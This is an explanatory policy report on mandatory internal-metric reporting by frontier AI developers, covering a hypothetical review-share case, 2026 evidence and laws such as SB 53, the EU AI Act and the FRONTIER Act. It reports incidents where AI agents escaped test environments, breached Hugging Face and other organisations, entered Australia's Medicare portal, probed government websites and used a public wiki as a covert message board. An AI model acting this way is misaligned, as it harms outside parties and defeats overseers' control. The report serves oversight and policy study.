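# Requiring AI developers to report internal metrics to regulators, and using the reports to open investigations

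## What a metric report is and how it could lead to an investigation

A metric report is a set of defined figures about a company's operations that the company files with a public authority on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would have to report figures on how they build, test and use their models internally. A regulator could track these figures from quarter to quarter and open an investigation when a change needs explaining.

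One reason for such a duty is that developers know what they are training and what their tests have found, while officials often do not. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) called this an information deficit between industry and government. The gap is wide where AI systems do AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported from an expert workshop that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that public tests of AI models cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this takes evidence from inside the companies.

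### Basic terms

In a training run, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters until the model does well on a large set of data and tasks. The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Laws and bills often define a frontier developer as one whose training run uses more than 10^26 operations. Only the largest runs reach that figure today, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI would add a second condition, $100 million of spending on training in the past year. It would also have the regulator revisit the compute threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

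An evaluation is a test of a model, such as whether it can break into a computer network or reproduce a published experiment. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model has been released to the public. Toner and colleagues found that staff at frontier companies often work with new models before the public can. Rules that apply only at release therefore miss part of the risk.

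AI R&D automation is the share of the work, review and decision-making in AI research and development that AI systems do. It is already high in programming, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). As AI does more of this work, people have more output to check and know less of it from having produced it themselves.

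### Five sources of information

A regulator can learn about a developer from several kinds of document, and a metric report replaces none of the others.

| Source | When the agency gets it | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric report | On fixed dates, such as every quarter | Comparable figures over time, including for quiet periods | Causes, and anything outside the defined figures |
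| Incident report | Soon after a specified event | The facts of one harmful or dangerous event | Slow changes that have not yet led to an event |
| Published safety framework | When the company adopts or revises it | The company's promises about testing and safeguards | Whether the company keeps them |
| Audit | When an outsider finishes an inspection | Whether practice and records match the company's account | Changes between one audit and the next |
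| One-off information request | After the agency asks | Detail on a question the agency already has | Matters that nobody thought to ask about |

Incident reports are the most familiar of the five. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). An incident report should cover events like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped a restricted test environment and got into systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI tools. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report near misses too, which would provide some warnings earlier. But human supervision may decline gradually for a long time without causing an incident or a near miss.

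A safety framework provides a standard, which figures alone do not. If a company has publicly promised that staff will review certain work, an agency can compare the company's conduct with that promise. Kodama and Chen point out that California makes such promises legally binding on large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Audits go deeper than either. ARI distinguishes evaluators, who test the model itself, from examiners, who inspect what the company does. An evaluator might discover that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examiner might discover that the company never ran the test. Outside reviewers can also challenge the reasoning behind a number. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised part of an Anthropic risk report.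 METR cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A form that collects only figures would not have revealed either problem. However, the more rigorous audits that researchers have proposed take months.

An information request is quick and precise, but whether a company must answer it depends on the law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a US bill of August 2026 that would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal metrics, including estimates of work completed without human review, though participation in the testing programme would remain voluntary. Even a compulsory request gives the agency only one reading, with no earlier figure for comparison unless the company happens to have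 recorded the same metric in the same way.

That earlier reading is the main thing a metric report adds. ARI based its design on the rules for listed US companies, which file every quarter and also soon after an important event. ARI prefers that reports contain auditable measures, which an outsider can recompute from logs or records, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work. A developer's own estimates would only supplement these measures.

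### From record to remedy

The route from a company's logs to a regulator's order has ten steps.

1. The developer records its work as it happens: which changes AI wrote, who reviewed them, what the computers were running.
2. It files the defined figures on the due date. If a reported quantity shifts significantly between dates, it makes a material-change filing, within four business days in ARI's design.
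3. A named officer certifies that the figures are complete and agree with the records.
4. The agency checks the filing for gaps and recomputes some figures from the underlying logs.
5. It compares the results with earlier quarters, with the developer's other figures and, where definitions match, with other developers.
6. If the comparison meets a trigger, a condition that the rules set in advance, the agency may or must take a stated step.
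7. It puts written questions to the developer.
8. If the answers leave a serious doubt, it opens a for-cause examination, an inspection of one developer for a specific reason. Its own staff or an accredited private body may carry this out.
9. It makes a finding on what happened and whether the developer broke a rule.
10. It imposes a remedy, if the finding supports one.

Most filings should go no further than the fifth step. An unusual figure is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove a violation. ARI's proposal would penalize developers for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. Punishing companies for a bad number alone would also give them a strong incentive to redefine the metric until the number looked better.

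### One developer, from 20% to 4%

Northmoor is a hypothetical AI developer. In the first quarter, its AI systems write 50,000 changes to its research code, and humans review 10,000 of them, or 20%. By the third quarter, the share reviewed has fallen to 4%. Northmoor has promised in its published safety framework that a human will approve every change to the software that monitors its AI agents.

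ARI has published a fictional account of a similar case, in which a company hands much of its evaluation work to a new AI system and its human review rate falls. The government examiner must first verify that the new rate is real. Northmoor's regulator does the same by recomputing the share from the logs. It gets 4% again, so it can rule out a clerical error. It still doesn't know the cause, because different events can produce the same percentage.

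| What happened | AI-written changes | Changes counted as human-reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Third quarter, if output grew fivefold and reviewers did as much as before | 250,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Third quarter, if output held steady and managers cut review | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Third quarter, if the company stopped counting 8,000 quick looks as review | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4% |

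Growth in output is a realistic explanation. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) uses that figure to estimate researchers' productivity. The increase took longer than Northmoor's, but the strain is similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. The change of definition is also realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may use "review" for anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

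The kind of work matters as much as the amount. Bodkin and colleagues studied changes to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The results also depended on the counting method. Across all changes, those written with AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor. So Northmoor's regulator needs the counts behind the percentage, split by type of work. If output grew fivefold, the 10,000 reviewed changes might include every change that affects model training, or none of them.

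By the company's own definition, 96% of its AI-written changes now go without human review, up from 80% two quarters earlier. Either the company's practice or its way of counting has changed a lot in a short time, which is enough to justify questions.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The review share bears only on the oversight it gets, so a fall in that share doesn't establish that the work has become less safe. The need for human review may also have fallen, because Northmoor's newer models make fewer mistakes or automated checks catch more of them. The regulator would learn more from another metric that Chan and colleagues propose, which records the defects in AI-generated work, their severity, when staff found them and what review the work had received. If staff were finding serious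 defects later and more often while review shrank, the regulator would have much stronger grounds for concern.

The fall also does not show that the old 20% was adequate. In the open-source projects, the review rate for changes without detected AI use held steady, yet by June 2026 reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. People can review the same share of the work while paying less attention to each piece. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat such metrics as guides for investigation, because a stable figure is not evidence of good understanding and a change does not prove that understanding is poor.

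Northmoor's regulator sends its questions. The company replies that output grew fivefold, that an AI reviewer now checks the work people do not, and that humans still approve every change to the monitoring software. Only the last claim concerns a promise the company made. The regulator has doubts about that claim because the logs do not separate the monitoring software from other software, so it opens a for-cause examination. Inspectors sample 400 changes to the monitoring software and find that no human approved 60 of them. They could also use the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which the responsible staff must explain a piece of work to an auditor without help from AI.

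The 60 unapproved changes breach the framework, but the 4% figure does not, because neither the law nor the company had set a minimum share for AI-written work in general. The regulator could order Northmoor to review the 60 changes and restore human approval, and could also impose a fine where the law makes the framework binding. If humans had approved all 400 changes, the regulator would have had no violation to punish. Under ARI's design, it could still ask for more detailed filings and use what it learned when it next revised the safety standards for every developer.

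## Deciding whether to make reporting mandatory

Frontier developers already publish some figures about their internal work, so a legislature must decide whether mandatory reporting would add enough to justify its burdens. The case for it depends on four premises: AI models can be dangerous before release, developers hold most of the evidence, they disclose it irregularly and in forms that outsiders cannot compare, and a regulator needs to know what is normal before a crisis occurs. The events of 2026 support all four premises, but some more strongly than others.

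### Danger before release

A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, traces a series of 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, to internal deployment. According to the report, the incidents involved all the leading AI companies. The report also points out that the documents companies publish with a new model describe that model but leave out how the company organises its research and how much of it AI agents now run.

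The case for mandatory reporting does not require a catastrophe to be close, and the evidence does not show that one is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company can cross such a threshold between product launches, when a rule tied to releases would not require it to tell anyone. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessment of one model at its public release for addressing risks from misaligned AI.

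### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic accepts that outsiders see too little of what happens inside AI companies. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, wrote in November that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research is done internally. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his full post. METR found that the company's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey.

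A company can hold evidence of an incident without knowing it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. Pistillo and colleagues cite work by Transluce, an outside research organisation, which found other traces of early rogue agent activity on a public website. A reporting duty would therefore help partly by making someone at the company examine the logs on a fixed date.

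### Who knew what in 2026, and when

Three OpenAI incidents show how much the delay can vary.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
| The Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and detailed reports followed on 26 August |
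| An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | The same day | OpenAI had published a report by 25 September |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident at least ten weeks after it happened. A deadline like California's 15 days might not have helped much, because a company can't report an incident before noticing it. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI learned of the incident, the report would have been due between mid-August and mid-September, depending on the exact day.

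Pistillo and colleagues report that in the September case, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If companies reported intervals like these every quarter, a regulator could see whether detection was getting faster or slower.

Companies have sometimes kept quiet about incidents they knew of. Fortune reported on 7 September that OpenAI had said nothing for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April.

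These cases most directly support incident reports. A quarterly form would not have revealed the Medicare intrusion, but it might have shown how many agents OpenAI was running and how many warnings no human had yet read. That evidence is weaker, but it would have been available before June.

### Figures on each company's own terms

Pistillo and colleagues describe disclosure about AI R&D automation as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. Anthropic and OpenAI sort research tasks with the same taxonomy, but Anthropic publishes automation levels as company-wide shares, while OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed. Both report that automated monitoring covers nearly all of their agents' activity. However, Anthropic's claim applies only to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's applies to most of its deployment settings but not all, so readers can't tell which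 company leaves more activity unmonitored.

Voluntary disclosure has also worked well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That changed when METR returned to Anthropic in the autumn.

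### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test so far of what a developer will voluntarily show an outsider. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might limit further acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

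According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

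Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

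The causes were harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

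The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the detailed account of what data METR saw and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway.

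McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Those are reasons not to publish the figures, but they don't justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them secret. The missing check on safety compute raises a separate problem. A developer can refuse to answer an evaluator who works by invitation, but a statute can require it to answer.

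METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but a regulator with the private version would have known how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed.

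### A baseline before a crisis

METR could estimate an acceleration only because Anthropic had older scores to compare with, including one for an unreleased 2022 model. The result still depends on the starting point, and Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Comparable records from several developers, kept since 2024, would have made it easier to choose between these explanations.

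The start date of mandatory reporting matters more when a metric changes quickly. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. If mandatory reporting had started in August, the first report would have shown 26%, and regulators would have had no record of the rise. Officials are already making decisions without such a record. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

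The premise that past reports provide a useful baseline is weaker for metrics that become less informative over time. A regulator will learn little from years of figures on the share of code written by AI once every company reports nearly 100%.

### Objections

Reporting takes money and, more importantly, the time of people who understand the data. METR's assessment took a little over half a person-year of its staff's time. It also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company. A quarterly filing should take much less work because a company can automate counts from its logs. ARI's spending threshold would also limit the requirement to large developers. The burden of reporting is a good reason to keep the form short, but a weak reason not to require one from companies of that size.

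Critics could also argue that precise-looking figures would reassure officials who should be worried. In METR's estimates, for example, defensible assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, a range that a single filed figure of 1.9 would hide. Regulators can require ranges and the data behind them, but without staff who can interpret both, a reporting duty could raise public confidence without improving safety.

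Leaks are a serious risk because an agency that holds every developer's figures is a more valuable target than any one company. OpenAI disclosed in September that its own agents had probed US government websites. ARI proposes exempting the filings from freedom-of-information requests and protecting them with security controls that match their sensitivity. A legislature can reduce the risk further by choosing less revealing metrics. For example, a competitor would learn much less from the share of work that humans review than from the research methods behind Anthropic's acceleration.

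Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from measuring. Some of METR's evidence came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and few companies would run such polls if their lawyers expected the results to reach a regulator. The regulator could require only defined counts from logs, which companies must keep anyway, and exempt exploratory surveys. It would lose some useful evidence, but companies might stop producing that evidence if they had to report everything.

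Pistillo and colleagues give the best evidence that a law could lock in its metrics too early. They argue that common metrics, such as the share of code that AI writes, have reached their ceiling or soon will, and that it is uncertain how such metrics relate to research progress. ARI would put only broad categories in the statute and leave definitions to the regulator. That keeps the law current, but changing a definition interrupts the data series that a baseline needs. A regulator that changes a definition should collect data under both the old and new definitions for a few quarters.

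The remaining objection is that targeted requests would work as well with less paperwork. The chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has made a similar case against routine collection of workforce data. For AI, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and urges Congress to obtain METR's full report. A subpoena could get more information from one company than a year of quarterly forms. But Congress would know to ask only because Anthropic had invited METR in and METR had disclosed the redactions. Targeted requests work best when there is already evidence of a possible problem and the company has kept the relevant records.

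As a middle course, a law could require developers to keep standard records and produce them within days of a request, with no routine filing. This would lower the risk of leaks and preserve past data, but the agency would have to decide when to request it. The choice depends largely on how quickly conditions inside a company can change. If they changed over several years, records on request would probably be enough. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months strengthens the argument for scheduled filing.

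### The alternatives and the parties behind them

Requiring only incident reports would be the least burdensome mandatory option. Incident reports also fit the Medicare and Hugging Face cases better than any metric does, but they miss gradual change.

Audits go deeper than reported metrics, but a developer's work can change before an audit is finished. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, roughly the period of METR's assessment. Quarterly metrics could help auditors decide which changes to examine first.

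Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer with continuing access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. METR's project was separate, but McCandlish considers it a good illustration of the idea. The company in that project still controlled which evidence reached the public, which is a weakness of voluntary arrangements. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that reporting forms don't cover, but a regulator would still need common definitions to compare their findings across companies.

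The US administration prefers self-policing. On 29 September, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. It could still provide a baseline if the auditors agreed on common figures and the companies let them share the results with the government. But a company could withdraw at any time, and would have the most reason to when its figures looked bad.

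Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both rejected calls to slow AI development. That position is compatible with mandatory reporting, since reporting metrics does not slow training. Sceptics may still suspect that reporting would prepare the way for controls, and they have some grounds, because Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments need this visibility to issue emergency orders or control the pace of frontier AI development.

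OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Altman later warned the UN Security Council that AI could move too fast for people to follow or intervene. Neither statement commits the company to regularly filing its internal figures with regulators. Anthropic also supports outside scrutiny, and has argued for keeping the most revealing evidence out of public view.

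ARI and Apollo go further, but they propose different first steps. ARI wants Congress to make disclosure mandatory and uniform now. It argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a delay would make the duty harder to establish just as the need for it increased. Apollo would first have a task force at a federal AI standards centre write a common standard. Companies could then use it to report directly to government or in the safety documents that existing and proposed laws require, and independent assessors would check the results. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will suffice in the long run, and cite METR's redactions and the abandoned check on safety compute as evidence. Apollo's route allows more time to find measures that work, but reporting would become mandatory later than under ARI's. ARI would limit the harm from a mistake by having its whole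 scheme lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

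## Reporting duties in current laws and bills

California's law and the EU's both require developers to describe their risks and promptly report serious incidents, but neither requires regular figures on how a company does its research. Neither law would have required Northmoor to tell a regulator that human review of its AI-written code had fallen from 20% to 4%. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four recurring duties: keeping a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Many of the rules also require incident reports, with varying deadlines.

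In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a quarterly filing that came closer to a metric report, but it never put the proposal into force. A bill now being revised in Congress could come even closer.

### California's quarterly summary

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The listed ways include carrying out a cyberattack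 without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control.

California's summaries are due every three months, as metric reports would be. *California SB 53* (2025), a page in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces a legislative finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law doesn't prescribe a format or any measurements for the summaries. Northmoor could write that it had assessed the risk from its internal agents and judged it low, without mentioning how much of their work people reviewed.

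A company that made no assessment in a given quarter could also argue that it had nothing to summarise, although its published framework must explain how it assesses internal risk. A company can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's agreement.

SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and, from January 2027, to publish an anonymised account of them every year. It does not require the office to review the quarterly summaries, so officials can decide whether to read them.

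The incident duty is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), only if death or bodily injury results. Nobody has reported that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone, so OpenAI might have owed California a report only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The same limit would apply to the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, so the 15-day deadline may never have started.

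The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to make a required filing, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

California may yet require developers to report automation levels, which record how far AI systems carry out research work by themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recommendation to do so from the state's Government Operations Agency. These figures, if filed when the summaries are already due, would have recorded the rapid rise at Anthropic in 2026 while it was happening. The legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to require them, because the law expressly authorises the Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only about federal rules that can stand in for California's incident reports.

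### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, the two main differences are that New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and to include more detail in their safety frameworks.

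Hochul's office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The department's staff already receive periodic returns from banks and insurers, which could matter if New York later decides to collect figures from developers. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mainly prepares for disasters.

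Illinois has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state's legislature passed it shortly before two members of Congress published a draft federal framework in June 2026. One of them was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Her office's list of answers about the draft names SB 315, SB 53 and RAISE as the leading state laws that the framework would take over (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

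### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A developer that has used at least that many to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance by other means. According to guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the AI Office may send companies that haven't signed more requests for information, because it knows less about how they manage risk.

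The Code sets incident deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must include a root cause analysis and any patterns the company has found in its monitoring. A regulator would therefore learn much more about an incident from them than from the short statement California requires.

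The Act does require a developer's technical documentation to give the number of parameters in the model, the computing power and time used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Signatories also send the office a report on a model's risks when they put it on the market, and for their most capable models they update the report at least every six months. These documents describe models, but they don't give the share of a company's research that AI systems carry out or how much of that work people check.

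The Act also leaves a gap for internal deployment, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Northmoor could use an unreleased model to write most of its research code for months before the Act clearly covered that model.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

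### The quarterly filing that Washington abandoned

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

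In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the filings quarterly. Each company would have reported whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and whether it had a cluster above a set size. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply.

That would have given officials a fixed date and the power to ask follow-up questions, two of the parts a metric scheme needs, but not a defined series of figures. The bureau could have asked Northmoor for its review share in one quarter and about something else in the next, so the answers would have been comparable only if the bureau kept asking for the same figures.

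The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to secure supplies for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president require reports and obtain information to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau reasoned that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on advanced AI, so the government needed to know how much of it American companies could provide and whether it was safe and reliable.

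The argument was reasonable but open to legal challenge. The bureau normally uses the power to survey an industry, whereas this rule would have required companies to report indefinitely. Critics objected that its real purpose was to oversee the safety of commercial products, for which Congress had given no mandate. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also ruled, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Wilful refusal to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for companies of this size, but can also bring up to a year in prison.

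No court tested the theory. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never issued a final rule. A future president could use the Defense Production Act the same way, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act's information-gathering powers. But a president can revoke an executive order in a day, which ends any reporting duty based on it and interrupts the continuous record that gives regular filings most of their value. A reporting series has a reasonable chance of lasting through a change of president only if legislation requires it.

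### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the June draft set reporting requirements similar to those in SB 53 and RAISE. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps that model and adds more outside checking. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

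| Tier | Test | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a summary of internal-use risk every three months, an annual outside audit and yearly registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also assessments by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses, at least every six months |

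A post on the forum LessWrong, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, praises the tiers for closing what it calls the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has been valued at $32 billion and has said very little in public. Under California's revenue test, such a company could avoid the heavier duties while training very large models. The lowest federal tier has no revenue test, so its duties would start as soon as a company crossed the compute threshold.

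The loophole is only partly closed, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A company that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to file quarterly summaries. It would have to publish reports only when it made a model available to others. If it kept every model in-house, it would report to the regulator only after an incident.

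The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill only allows the thresholds to be raised. ARI argues for revisiting the compute threshold because algorithms keep getting more efficient, but responding to that trend would require a power to lower it.

For large developers, the bill improves in several small ways on the summary California requires. A company could depart from the three-month schedule only with the Under Secretary's agreement. Each time, it would have to summarise "an assessment" of internal-use risk, which would make it harder to avoid filing by not doing an assessment. The Under Secretary would also have to review every filing.

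The quarterly summary would still be narrative. The Under Secretary could set its format, and might try to use that power to require a table of figures. But the bill lets the Under Secretary demand additional information by regulation for incident reports, and has no such clause for the summaries. A developer that did not want to disclose its review share could argue that Congress left the power out on purpose. Adding a sentence to the bill that extends the power to the summaries would settle the matter.

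Regulators might also receive figures through an IVO. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan listing the metrics it intends to use, and its assessments would have to cover the risks of internal use. It would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. But only the largest companies would have an IVO, each would choose its own, and two IVOs might measure human review differently unless the government's minimum requirements defined it.

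The incident clause is much wider than California's. It would cover loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by about 23 July. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that agents attacking an outside website during a test had never left its control.

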